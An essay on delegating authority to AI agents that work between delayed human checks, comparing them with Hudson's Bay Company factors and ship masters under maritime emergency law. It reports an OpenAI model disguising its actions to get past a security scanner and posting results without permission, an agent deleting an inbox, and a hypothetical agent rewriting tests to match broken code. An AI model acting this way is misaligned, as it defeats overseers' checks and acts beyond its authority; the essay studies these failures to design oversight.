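# How much authority to delegate to AI agents that act between delayed oversight checks

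## Why the time between checks matters

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that can run commands, edit files, use websites and send messages as well as write text. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents researchers' disagreement about what the term covers. One definition it quotes, from OpenAI, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

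A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent may be a person, a spacecraft's software or an AI system. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, so it checks from time to time and must decide how much the agent should be allowed to do between checks. Trading companies had this old problem with their managers overseas, governments had it with their ambassadors, and space agencies have it with probes too distant to steer by hand.

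Suppose a developer maintains the software for an online shop. At ten in the evening she gives a coding agent a list of failing tests (small programs that show whether the main program does what it should) and goes to bed. She has told it to repair the code until the tests pass, leave the payment code alone, submit every change for her review, and put nothing live on the shop's site. At six she reviews its work. This is a check, an occasion on which the principal examines what the agent did and can correct it. The time between checks is the check interval, which in this case is eight hours. The agent's discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking, such as which test to start with and whether to patch a function or rewrite it.

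An agent working on code overnight might go wrong in two ways. It might overreach, which means taking a single action outside the authority it was given, such as putting an untested change live at 3 a.m. Or it might drift, which means moving gradually away from its instructions or goal. For example, it might loosen one test at 11 p.m. because the test seems too strict, loosen four more at 1 a.m. for the same reason, and by 5 a.m. be rewriting tests to agree with the broken code.

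A filter that blocks forbidden commands will stop the three o'clock release but do very little about the tests. OpenAI had this problem with a model it built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that watching single actions was no longer enough, because steps that each looked acceptable could add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can halt it.

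### How long agents now run

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists "long unattended runs" among the model's ordinary uses, along with hard coding and research. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, reports meeting people online almost daily who say they leave coding agents alone for hours or even days.

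Most runs are shorter than these. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, according to company figures quoted by the newsletter Latent Space.

The hours cited in news about AI agents often measure how long a task would take a person, rather than how long an agent works between checks. For example, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agent may take far less time. People may also step in during a long task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

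One reason not to check more often is that the principal needs to sleep. If an agent stops at 10:15 p.m. to ask a needless question, it loses a night of work, and Anthropic's guide includes advice for developers whose agents do this. Another reason is that there is too much to check. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent took ten actions a minute, a researcher who spent the whole day approving actions would have to approve 31 a minute.

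### The delay is longer than the check interval

The delay that matters has three parts: the time until someone looks, the time that person needs to understand what happened, and the time a correction needs to take effect. If a fault begins at one minute past ten, the developer does not see it until six. She then has to work out what happened, and the agent keeps acting until her correction takes effect.

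Understanding can easily be the worst of the three. Gorman, who trains software developers, looked into some claims that agents had worked successfully for long periods unattended, and found that the agents had usually failed without anyone noticing. His evidence comes from mutation testing, in which a tester plants small faults in a program to see whether the program's own tests catch them. When the tests miss the planted faults, they are probably missing real ones too. For the shop, this means that a check ends the delay only if it finds the fault. If the developer looks at six, sees that the tests pass and lets the agent carry on, the delay continues until a later check finds it.

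Gorman's conclusion that reliable long unattended coding is "highly improbable" is too strong as a general claim, and the thirty-hour proof is a good counterexample. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, so verifying it takes little human time however long the agent worked. Most software has no check that good. Its tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and in the drift example the agent was editing the tests.

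Correction can also be slow. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, quickly noticed that her agent was deleting her email inbox but had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it. For an envoy abroad or a distant spacecraft, the correction also takes time to arrive. Sometimes stopping the agent doesn't undo what it did. OpenAI's long-running model once posted results publicly without permission, and although the company quickly took the post down, other people had already seen the work and built on it.

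### Counting actions instead of hours

Exposure is what an agent can do, and the harm it can cause, before a check detects a fault and a correction stops it. A rough formula is enough:

exposure = actions per hour × (time until someone looks + time to understand + time for the correction to work) × weight for what nobody can undo

Suppose the shop's agent takes ten actions a minute, or 600 an hour. The developer checks its work every eight hours and spends thirty minutes reviewing it while the agent keeps running. If her order to stop takes effect immediately, the agent can act for eight and a half hours before she corrects it, which is 600 × 8.5 = 5,100 actions.

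That is the worst case, in which the fault begins at the very start of the interval. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, it begins four hours before the next check on average, which leads to 2,700 actions. Pausing the agent before reading lowers the worst case to 4,800. If the first check misses the fault and the next one catches it eight hours later, the worst case rises to 9,900. Missing the fault makes by far the biggest difference, which is a reason to care about the quality of a check at least as much as its timing.

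The weight matters more than any of this. Most of the 5,100 actions will be harmless, such as opening a file, running a test, or changing a line that the developer can restore with one command because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. But nobody can unsend a message to customers or recover a deleted database that has no backup. If one action in a hundred is this hard to undo, the weight is 0.01 and the exposure is 51 irreversible actions.

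A principal can lower that number without checking any earlier. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes an arrangement much like the shop's. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that works through eight of Holloran's software projects, repairing failed builds and adding features he requested the night before. The agent submits its changes as proposals, which Holloran reviews and merges himself. If a proposal contains thousands of bad edits, he loses some reading time and rejects it with a click, as long as he spots them.

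Small error rates also add up over long runs. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty of them. Such a system would have about a 36% chance of completing all twenty without a mistake, so nearly two runs in three would contain one. Anadkat was speaking in February 2026 and models have improved a good deal since, but a night's work is also much longer than twenty steps. An agent that got 999 actions in 1,000 right would still make about five mistakes in 5,100, and its chance of making none would be roughly 0.6%. These estimates assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs its own. Coding agents do repair many of theirs, so fewer should remain by morning.

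The number of hours between checks is a poor measure of how much an agent does unchecked. An official posted abroad who makes ten important decisions a day and waits a year for a reply from home makes 3,650 decisions in that time. That is fewer than the 5,100 actions the coding agent takes in one night, although the official's delay is about a thousand times as long. The number of actions can also grow while the hours stay the same. Anthropic sells a fast mode for its newest model that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. If actions sped up in proportion, the agent would take 12,750 in the same night, and the developer would have to check about every two hours and fifty-four minutes to keep the number between checks at 5,100. Four agents working side by side at the original speed would take 20,400 actions in a night.

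Counting the actions taken between checks has a weakness, because some actions matter far more than others. Signing a treaty and opening a file each count as one. Any comparison between an ambassador and a coding agent therefore depends heavily on how much weight we give each action, which is a judgement. Still, the count reflects how much can happen before anyone can stop it, which a comparison in days or hours does not.

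### Four explanations for the same damage

At six, the developer finds that the agent has changed the payment code, which she had told it to leave alone. This could have happened in four quite different ways.

The agent may have been pursuing a different goal. Perhaps its training rewarded passing tests by any route, and it went around her ban because the ban was in the way. OpenAI saw similar behavior when a security scanner blocked its long-running model. The model disguised what it was doing and wrote openly that it did so to get past the scanner. The remedy is different training, or for a human agent different pay or a different person, rather than clearer orders. It also requires locks that work whatever the agent's goal.

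The agent may instead have misunderstood her. She used "payment code" to mean all the code that touches customers' money, but the agent took it to mean the folder with that name, and the function it changed was outside that folder. If the agent had set out its plan before she went to bed, she could have corrected it in five minutes and prevented the mistake.

The agent may also have lost the instruction. A long run produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary (context compaction), which may omit the instruction. Yue had told her agent to ask before acting. It behaved well for weeks in a test inbox but, by her account, lost the instruction in the real one. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them specifically to do this helped. Otherwise, the remedy is to repeat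 the instruction or store it where no summary can remove it.

Finally, something nobody foresaw may have happened overnight. Suppose the bank that handles the shop's payments changed its system at 2 a.m., and every purchase began to fail. The developer hadn't planned for this when she banned changes to the payment code. A good human colleague might have changed the code too, and she might have been grateful. The agent had neither a way to reach her nor an instruction for what to do when her orders didn't fit the situation, even if that was only to stop and wait.

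The altered code could look the same in all four cases, so much of the review goes into telling them apart. A principal who guesses wrong will apply a remedy that doesn't work.

### Autonomy and authority

People often mean one of two things by giving an agent "more autonomy." Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They describe five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The same model with the same tools can work at any of the five, so autonomy in this sense is a design decision, separate from capability. Lassiter and Bent instead treat it as the agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful for deciding how much to delegate, because a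 principal can change an agent's design right away but not its capacity.

Authority is what the principal allows the agent to do, which neither definition covers. It can vary independently of autonomy. Holloran's agent has a lot of autonomy because it works through whole sessions alone, but little authority because it may only propose. If an agent may change a live website, but only while a developer sits beside it and confirms each step, it has a lot of authority and little autonomy.

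An agent can overreach when it is able to do more than it is authorized to do. The shop's agent, for example, may hold a password that its orders forbid it to use. Taking the password away prevents that misuse, but also prevents any useful work that requires the password. The passage of time doesn't give an agent more authority, because a developer who raises no objection while asleep hasn't agreed to anything.

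Principals have used four kinds of mechanism to keep distant agents within their authority, and each takes effect at a different point in the delay. Standing instructions are orders that stay in force until someone changes them, like the ban on touching the payment code. They apply from the first minute, provided the agent understands them, retains them and intends to follow them. Limits on discretion narrow the agent's choices, for instance with a spending cap or a rule that only a human may merge code. If software enforces the limit, it holds even while everyone is asleep. Recall withdraws the agent's authority while it is still acting, but only after news of the trouble has reached the principal and the order has reached the agent.

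After-action review examines the agent's conduct once the task or term is over, so it cannot undo any of the 5,100 actions. A human agent who expects to answer for them may behave better in the meantime. It is much less clear that an AI agent would, but its developers can still use what they learn. OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to build new tests and safeguards, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones had, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

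## The Hudson's Bay Company and its traders overseas

The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in London in 1670, bought furs from Cree and other Indigenous traders at a handful of posts on Hudson Bay, in what is now northern Canada. A committee of directors ran the company from London. A manager called the chief factor ran each post, often with a few dozen men under him, and for most of the year the directors did not know what he was doing.

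The directors could check on a factor once a year. Their ships left in early summer with trade goods, new men and letters, and brought back furs, journals, account books and replies. If he sent a question home in September, he had his answer the following summer. He could acknowledge an order by the ship that brought it, but the directors often had to wait another year to learn whether he had carried it out. No supply ship reached the post at Albany in 1698, and the company tried to keep two years' goods in its warehouses in case a ship failed to arrive, according to Ray (1975), in *The Early Hudson's Bay Company Account Books as Sources for Historical Research*.

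Decisions made in London were often out of date on arrival. In 1684 the directors promoted a young man named James Walker to second-in-command at Port Nelson, but the governor there sent him home for quarrelling. He left on the same ship that had brought news of his promotion. Orders could also fail to arrive. In 1682 the directors came to suspect Thomas Phipps, a warehouse keeper, of helping a rival expedition and wrote ordering his removal, but the ship carrying the letter sank. Phipps stayed at his post, returning employees vouched for him, and by 1685 the directors had put him in command of Port Nelson. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) describes both cases.

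A post went a year between checks, far longer than the coding agent's eight hours, but it did most of its business in just a few days. Trading parties often numbered 60 to 200 men and finished in two or three days. A monthly inspection would have added little unless it coincided with the trading.

### The controls, and what each was for

The misconduct that most worried the directors was private trade, in which employees bought furs for themselves instead of for the company. The directors also had to deal with idleness, drink, quarrels, false reports, and men who threatened to leave when the company could least spare them.

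The company's controls began with standing instructions. At York Fort in 1718, every man swore to obey the chief factor's lawful commands, to defend the company's interests, to trade with nobody unless ordered to, and to name anyone he caught trading privately. In 1776 a surgeon, John Agnew, signed a contract with much the same promises and a clause that let the directors recall him early. These orders dealt with disobedience and private trade and left the daily running of a post to its factor. They also needed repeating, and in 1757 the chief at Albany read the contract aloud to his men. Repeating instructions also suits AI agents that lose theirs on long runs.

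Factors disobeyed orders, sometimes for decent reasons. James Isham, the chief at York in 1738, ignored an order to send home a sawyer because the man was useful and had been maimed in the company's service. He told London so in his next letter. A principal can tolerate a good deal of such disobedience, because the agent reports it and the principal can send orders on next year's ship to reverse it.

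The company used pay to discourage idleness and early departure. Most men signed on for three to five years, and many new labourers had wages that rose over the contract. Michael White, who went out in 1736, was to earn £4, £4, £6, £6 and £10 in successive years. If the factor had sent him home for misconduct after two years, he would have lost £22 of the £30. The company also held back lump sums until a contract ended. The labourer Anthony Henday signed in 1757 for £20 a year, with another £20 at the end if he behaved to the company's satisfaction.

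The company also used long contracts to limit bargaining, since a man could negotiate only when his contract expired. In 1705, when England was at war with France and too few recruits were arriving, 18 men at Albany agreed to stay on, but none would accept less than £24 a year, more than twice what most labourers started on. Their demand was legal, and the directors had no way to stop it. An agent who is hard to replace has power over his principal, however well he is supervised.

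Financial penalties, which worked like bonds, were aimed at private trade. Agnew earned £40 a year, and any breach of his contract would cost him all the wages he was owed plus £80. A company bye-law of 1739 took a private trader's wages and any shares he held, and fined him three times the value of the goods. Some arithmetic shows how far the fine could deter anyone. Suppose a man hides furs worth *v*, and the chance that he is caught and punished is *p*. If he gets away with it he gains *v*, and if he doesn't he loses the furs and pays 3*v*. His expected gain is

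(1 − *p*)*v* − 3*pv* = (1 − 4*p*)*v*

which is positive whenever *p* is below one in four. If he also forfeits wages equal to the value of the furs, the threshold falls to one in five. So the penalties were heavy enough to work with quite patchy detection, provided that the directors punished the people they caught.

The company meant to detect private trade through searches and informers. The directors were undecided about such trade at first, and in 1674 they let a new governor trade in anything except beaver. By 1680 they were inspecting parcels and having private letters to the Bay read out in committee, and in 1682 they arranged for three customs officers to board a returning ship in the Thames. Geography helped, because Hudson Bay offered far fewer places for illegal trade than the coast of Africa.

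From 1700 the company made its own searches harder by letting men trap animals themselves and keep half the sale price. Stephen (2006), in *Masters and Servants*, calculates that one chief factor's furs in 1725 brought him an extra three-quarters of his salary. A marten a man had trapped looked the same as one he had bought, so anyone who traded on the side could claim to have trapped the furs himself.

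The chief factor also ran the searches at his own post. Between 1727 and 1729 York sent home four labourers for private trade. When London complained in 1736 that illicit brandy was reaching the posts, where men could use it to buy furs, the chief and council at Moose replied that this was "almost impossible" there. Two years later a different chief at Moose reported that hundreds of gallons had come ashore in a single year. London could not rely on the first answer because it came from the men under suspicion.

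The last control was social. The company increasingly recruited its labourers from the Orkney Islands, took on apprentices for seven or eight years, and promoted from within, so an ambitious man depended on the good opinion of his superiors and the directors in London. Employees could write to the directors privately or call on them after coming home, and ship captains went back and forth every year. A factor who lied in his letters therefore risked being contradicted by other people's reports.

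Factors also gave a share to the people who could have reported them. Andrew Graham, a company officer, wrote in 1771 that factors gave furs to everybody at the post, from 80 martens and two beaver coats for the second-in-command down to a beaver skin and a moose skin for each ordinary hand. They gave presents to the captains and crews of the supply ships as well, and the captains bought the private furs to resell in Europe. Close ties may have kept the peace at a post, but here they also involved every possible witness in the offence.

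### How the account books worked

London's best instrument was arithmetic. Clerks did not record individual sales, because there wasn't time during the rush. They counted the goods in the warehouse instead, and worked out the year's trade from what was missing. Ray reconstructs the method:

goods traded = opening stock + goods received or made − goods sold to employees − goods used or given away − closing stock

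In 1724–25, for instance, Fort Churchill started with 614 pounds of beads and had 480 pounds left at the end. The employees had bought none and the factor had given none away, so he must have traded 134 pounds. The official price was two "made beaver" a pound, and one made beaver was the value of a prime beaver pelt. The beads should therefore have brought in furs worth 268 made beaver.

The directors could work out what the furs should have been worth at official prices by adding up every kind of goods in this way. The furs were always worth more, because factors gave short measure or drove harder bargains than the price list required. The company called the difference the overplus. At Churchill that year the furs came to about 4,669 made beaver, of which 567 was overplus, so the factor did roughly 14% better than the official rate.

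A factor who slipped furs out of the warehouse would lower his overplus, which the directors could compare with earlier years and with other posts. Richard Norton took charge of Churchill in 1723, and four years later the directors temporarily relieved him, telling him that his overplus was too low. They had inferred poor performance from across the ocean without seeing his transactions, but they couldn't tell from the number alone whether he was dishonest, inexperienced or unlucky. They sent him to York to learn the business better.

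After Norton returned to command in 1731, he also held back some furs in good years and added them to the total in bad ones, so London saw a steady overplus. He could do this because much of his overplus came from ceremonial gift exchanges. The goods he gave away went into the books as expenses, but visitors handed their furs to him in person, and nobody else counted them. A factor who relied on short measure would have found this much harder, since he learned his overplus only at the final stocktaking and would have needed a clerk's help to falsify the entries.

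The comparison could detect a sudden change, but not steady theft. If a factor kept a tenth of the surplus every year, his reported figures would rise and fall with the true ones, and if every factor did the same, comparing posts would reveal nothing either. Ray thinks that fear of dismissal kept such skimming to a small and fairly fixed percentage, which is plausible but a guess, because the stolen furs were never recorded. Counting skins would also miss a swap. In 1721 York's warehouse keeper was accused of taking the company's best furs and replacing them with the worst of his own.

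Checks on the overnight coding agent have the same weakness. A developer can compare the agent's reports with records it cannot edit, such as the bank's list of payments. But if the agent writes the only record of some part of its work, she has no independent record to check it against, just as London had none for the gift furs.

### Did the company control its managers?

Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argued in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem of controlling managers who were a year away by letter, and that it limited their opportunism through employment contracts, control systems such as the accounts, and a social structure that suited its aims. Historians had previously assumed that no company could control managers at such a distance.

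Carlos and Nicholas followed this with a mathematical test in *Managing the Manager* (1993). They built a principal-agent model, in which an employer sets the terms and the employee then acts in his own interest under them. They used the company's records to put numbers into the model and simulated how the company fared. Their estimates suggested that self-serving managers were a potential problem for chartered companies, but that the Hudson's Bay Company had its managers under control. This method improves on arguing from anecdotes, but it still depends on the company's records, which would not include furs that traders had hidden.

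In May 1770 the directors wrote to Humphrey Marten, the chief at Albany, that they believed someone there had hidden a box containing 200 otter and "Catts" skins and some beaver coats. They told him to search upstairs in the south shed, as privately as he could. They also announced a new pay scheme, with higher salaries for officers and a commission on the company's furs, to replace the old payment for private trapping. In September Marten sent back the contents of the box and confessed that his "constant Custom" had been to put by 250 to 300 marten skins for himself every year. He wrote that he had trapped many of them, and that now the company paid him properly he had no need of the rest.

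Graham reckoned that the new scheme would nearly double a factor's income, and suggested that any factor who complained about it must have been making a lot of money from private trade. But Marten learned of the raise and of the directors' suspicions at the same time, so nobody can say which of them moved him, and his case doesn't prove that good pay cures dishonesty. The directors in London knew where to look because somebody had told them about a habit that the account books had failed to expose for years.

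The directors often knew about private trade and did nothing. Stephen names six chief factors, including Marten, whose private trade they overlooked. In 1688 the directors told George Geyer, governor at Port Nelson, that they had heard many complaints about the beaver he was hiding to ship home for himself, "yett Wee have overlook't all". The French had taken the company's posts on James Bay two years earlier, and the company needed to keep him. It paid him bonuses of £100 in 1690, 1691 and 1692. Even an enormous contractual penalty does little to deter an agent if the principal needs him too much to impose it, because the chance of punishment is close to zero.

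Jones and Ville (1996), in *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?*, disputed a related claim by Carlos and Nicholas, that chartered companies had lower costs than individual traders. They found no specific evidence for it. This weakens one argument that the companies controlled their managers, though it doesn't show that they failed to. A company with a royal monopoly can survive a lot of waste, so its long life is poor evidence of good supervision.

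The letters show that, in private trade, senior overseas employees of both the Hudson's Bay Company and the East India Company mostly served themselves, and that London could only sometimes persuade them to do otherwise. It would be too harsh to describe the whole business this way. The factors kept the posts running and sent home furs every year, and even Norton's trick with the overplus was an attempt to meet London's target. The directors controlled what they could count much better than anything else, and the model's favourable result is most reliable for that part of the business.

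The directors could leave a factor alone for a year because no single act of private trade could ruin the company. A stolen marten skin cost it only the price of the skin. They could therefore tolerate some theft and correct the worst of it later, usually by dismissal rather than the formal trials that Spain held for its colonial officials.

### Allowing private trade instead

The East India Company, which traded in Asia from 1600, also began by banning private trade, but the ban failed. Almost all of its factors in the seventeenth century faced accusations of private trading, according to the historian K. N. Chaudhuri, whom Stephen cites. In 1620 its council at Surat, in India, warned the directors that without some toleration "none but desperate men will sail our ships". By the eighteenth century the company had lifted most of the restrictions, and private trade had become a main attraction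 of the job. The company also rewarded good performance with private cargo space, which gave factors who wanted to trade more for themselves a reason to work harder for the company.

Reason's *Mutiny and Bounty* (2006) reports on a study of 4,572 of the company's voyages by the sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman. Captains disobeyed orders and used the company's ships for their own deals, and in the process explored new regions and made contacts the directors had never planned for. Erikson and Bearman conclude that imperfect control brought the company long-term gains. Its rival, the Dutch East India Company, controlled its agents more closely from a headquarters on Java.

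This is the best historical argument for leaving agents a lot of discretion, but it depends on there being enough trade for everyone. A captain who opened a new port in Asia could enrich both himself and his employer, whereas the skins a factor bought for himself at a fur post were mostly skins he could have bought for the company. The Royal African Company, which traded on the West African coast and shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic, had the same problem. It allowed its officers a modest private trade at first, then ended this in 1680 and raised their salaries. By one historian's figures, its chief agent's salary rose from £400 a year to £1,100, with a further £200 after three years. The Hudson's Bay Company also replaced private trade with higher salaries ninety years later, when competition was cutting into its profits.

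The choice also affects which other controls work. In *Agents with Principles*, Wezel and Ruef (2017) studied the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers whom the Dutch company employed between 1700 and 1796. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command. When it put private trade above the chain of command, social bonds among the men did more to reduce it. Desertion is much easier to see than fraud, so the result may not apply to a factor hiding furs. But it does suggest that a principal who loosens the rules can't expect the old inspections to work as well as before.

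The Royal African Company's letters show that it adjusted its orders as conditions changed. Van Waijenburg and Ruderman (2023), in *(UN)Principled Agents*, collected 292 letters of instruction that the company wrote to the captains of its slave ships between 1685 and 1706, about thirteen a year, and classified every command in them. After the company lost its monopoly in 1698, private traders crowded the African coast, which made its agents there harder to keep loyal. The company adapted quickly because its captains were always sailing to the coast and could watch the agents for it. A captain was a useful check as long as he had no stake in what he was inspecting, but the Hudson's Bay Company captains who bought furs from its factors did have a stake.

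## A ship master's authority in an emergency, and how the telegraph reduced it

A factor on Hudson Bay who was unsure what London wanted could usually wait for next summer's ship, but the master, or captain, of a damaged merchant ship often had to decide sooner. He might be in an unfamiliar port with a broken mast, no money and a hold full of other people's goods, and a letter to any of the owners would take weeks.

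A ship's master ordinarily had no right to sell the cargo or borrow against it, because the merchants had hired the ship only to carry and deliver it. Courts made an exception for emergencies, which lawyers call agency of necessity. Under it, a person looking after someone else's property can bind the owner to a transaction the owner never authorised.

Most of the older cases concern bottomry, a loan the master secured on the ship and sometimes also on the cargo and the freight (the fee for carrying it). The lender got his money back only if the ship arrived, so he charged high interest. An owner could approve the loan afterwards, as governments sometimes did with an envoy's unauthorised treaty, but the doctrine matters most when the owner refuses.

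### The Gratitudine and the four conditions

Lawyers once thought that a master could not pledge cargo, however great the need, as the court noted in *Insurance Co. v. Gossler*. Sir William Scott, the judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, disagreed in *The Gratitudine* (1801), in which a master had pledged the cargo to raise money in a foreign port. According to the summary of his reasoning in *The Julia Blake* (Circuit Court, S. D. New York, 1879), a master is the cargo owner's agent for carrying and delivering the goods, and becomes an agent for selling or pledging them only when the particular case makes it necessary.

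Scott also answered the complaint that this was unfair to the merchants. If a master sold part of the cargo to pay for repairs, he said, "all must finally contribute". The American judge Story, who quoted him in *The Packet* (1823), compared such a sale to throwing goods overboard to save a ship, because in both cases one owner loses his property for the common good. Suppose the ship, freight and cargo are together worth £10,000, and the master sells £1,000 of goods to continue the voyage. A merchant with £2,000 of goods aboard bears £200 of the loss, whether or not the master sold any of his. A loan secured on the ship, freight and cargo spreads the cost in much the same way from the start.

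Together, the later judgments required a master to meet four conditions. The need had to be real and connected with the voyage, not just with the shipowner's profits. He must have had no practicable way of getting instructions in time. He had to act as a prudent person would have in his place. And he had to act in good faith for the owner of the property he was dealing with, which was awkward because he served both the ship's owner and the cargo's owner.

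In *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), Sir Montague Smith said that a course was necessary "in a mercantile sense" if a wise and prudent man would judge it apparently the best for the people he was acting for. A course could therefore be necessary even if the master had other choices. This would have left masters a great deal of freedom if they hadn't also had to try to ask the people they were acting for.

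### When a master had to ask

The duty to ask was already in the law before Morse. The Privy Council, the London court that heard the final appeals in these cases, stated it in *The Hamburg* (1864). A master had to contact the cargo's owners, or at least try, if he could reasonably expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. The test compares two lengths of time:

- if an answer would arrive before the decision has to be made, the master must ask;
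- if the decision can't wait that long, he may act.

Distance matters only because it affects how long a reply takes. Once the master had written, he did not have to wait indefinitely for an answer. In *The Karnak* (Privy Council, 1869), a ship carrying 720 bales of cotton from Galveston to Liverpool put into Bermuda damaged. The master wrote to the agent of the ship's and cargo's owners. He waited long enough for a reply to arrive, then pledged the ship, freight and cargo to borrow money for the repairs. The court upheld the pledge.

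Courts also became stricter about what the message had to contain. In *Wilkinson v Wilson*, also known as *The Bonaparte*, a British consul wrote on a master's behalf to the merchants in Hull who were expecting the cargo. He described the damage but did not mention repairs or ask for money. Nobody replied, the master pledged the cargo in March 1849, and the judges accepted the letter as sufficient notice. By 1879 the Circuit Court read the English cases as requiring the master to tell the owner that he needed to pledge the cargo, as well as that he needed to spend money. The stricter rule is better because news of damage alone gives a merchant nothing to decide. If he knows the master is about to pledge his cargo, he can send money, refuse, or arrange to collect it.

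### What the telegraph changed

The *Julia Blake* left Rio de Janeiro for New York in March 1876 with 582 logs of rosewood. In early May her masts fell in fair weather because they and the rigging were rotten. She reached St. Thomas, a Danish island in the Caribbean, on 27 May, and two days later her master, Abraham Knowlton, telegraphed the ship's owner in Nova Scotia.

Knowlton sent nothing to Cunningham & Sons of Philadelphia, who owned most of the rosewood. His letter of instructions named them and also Lamb & Co., the firm he should use if he had to stop at St. Thomas. He told Lamb & Co. that he had lost the letter. On 1 June they wrote by sea to the man in Rio who had shipped the logs, but didn't mention a loan. Their letter reached him on 13 July, and his answer arrived after the ship had sailed in early August.

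The telegraph to the United States worked the whole time. The line to Rio worked until 21 July, and after that a message took about five days. Messages to Rio cost about $5.25 a word in gold, so twenty words would have cost $105. Knowlton instead ran up $11,600 in repairs and expenses and borrowed the money from the Bank of St. Thomas at 14%, pledging the ship, the freight and the rosewood.

He might not have wanted to ask Cunningham & Sons because they would surely have said no. If the 14% was a flat charge for the voyage, the debt came to $13,224. The ship raised about $3,500 after her crew's wages and the costs of the sale, and the unpaid freight was about $450. That left roughly $9,270 to be paid from the rosewood, which was worth $18,000. The logs would have kept for months in a shed, and another ship could have taken them to New York for $1,000 to $1,500.

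The Circuit Court held the pledge of the cargo void because Knowlton could have telegraphed the owners and so had no authority to act for them. If the sea post to Rio had been his only link, he could have argued that no answer would reach him before the ship was ready. He would probably have lost anyway, since the trial judge also found that he had acted imprudently and in bad faith. The case therefore does not isolate the telegraph's effect, although the judges' main ground was that he could have asked the owners.

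Like the Privy Council in *The Hamburg*, they thought they were applying an existing rule, which by their account had not changed since Scott's day. A master had more authority over the cargo when he could not reach its owner, so each new cable station reduced that authority without any change in the law.

The same comparison applies to the coding agent that repairs an online shop overnight. If it can wake the developer with a call within a minute, very few decisions are too urgent to wait for her. She therefore reduces what the agent has reason to do alone by giving it a way to call her, provided that she answers.

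### Losing contact again

War sometimes cut a master off from instructions even after the telegraph arrived. During the Franco-Prussian war the *Argos* carried petroleum to Le Havre, where the harbour was full of munitions and the authorities had banned the landing of flammable cargo. Nobody came to collect the petroleum, so the master took it back to London. The Privy Council let the shipowners charge for the return trip, and added that the master's authority "would not have arisen if he could have obtained instructions", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012).

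Being out of contact was not enough on its own, however. The High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947) concerned the *Mangola*, which was carrying flour to Singapore when the navy diverted her to Batavia (now Jakarta) in February 1942. Singapore fell a week after she reached Batavia. The navy had forbidden the use of the ship's radio, and an officer told the master, wrongly, that the telegraph would take no private messages. The master sailed safely to Australia, and the shipping company then made the flour's owner pay another £795 for the trip.

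Four of the five judges ordered the company to give the money back. They held that the master had fled to save the ship and everything in her, and had not made the voyage to preserve the flour. Although his decision to leave was obviously sensible, an agent who acts mainly for other reasons can't charge one principal for an emergency service, even if that principal benefits.

### The Winson and the owner who doesn't answer

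By the 1970s a cargo owner could almost always be reached, but might not answer. *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India* (House of Lords, 1981), usually called *The Winson*, began when a ship carrying American wheat to India ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Professional salvors unloaded 15,429 tonnes of the wheat into barges and took it to Manila. It would have spoiled quickly in the open, so they rented space in a warehouse and on another ship. The Food Corporation of India, a state company that owned the wheat, knew about the storage but gave no instructions, and later refused to pay $110,982 of the cost.

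The company argued that the salvors could not claim an emergency authority because they could have contacted it at any time. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the salvors. The UK Supreme Court later explained that Lord Diplock had limited the old condition about communication to agents who bind an owner to a contract with somebody else. The salvors had rented the storage in their own name. As bailees, or people who hold goods for someone else, they had a duty to take reasonable care of the wheat, so they could recover the reasonable cost of doing so as long as the owner had given no contrary instructions.

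Lord Diplock said in *The Winson* that English law does not make an owner pay for a benefit forced on him, so a stranger who had rescued the wheat uninvited could not have charged the owner for doing so. The salvors, however, already had a relationship with the owner that required them to look after its property.

So under *The Winson*, the salvors could keep the wheat dry and charge the owner for it, but they could not have sold it on the owner's behalf merely because the owner had not answered letters. Lord Diplock's reference to contrary instructions also matters for the shop. When the bank changes its system at 2 a.m. and payments begin to fail, the agent may have good reason to save the error records and prepare a repair for the developer to read, but her order to leave the payment code alone still applies even if she doesn't reply.

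### Who checks the emergency

The obvious problem with agency of necessity is that the agent decides whether there is an emergency. Knowlton chose the repairs, certified the bills and told everyone else what the owners had said. Lamb & Co. complained afterwards that he had spent more than they would have allowed, and that they saw many of the bills only when the ship was ready to leave.

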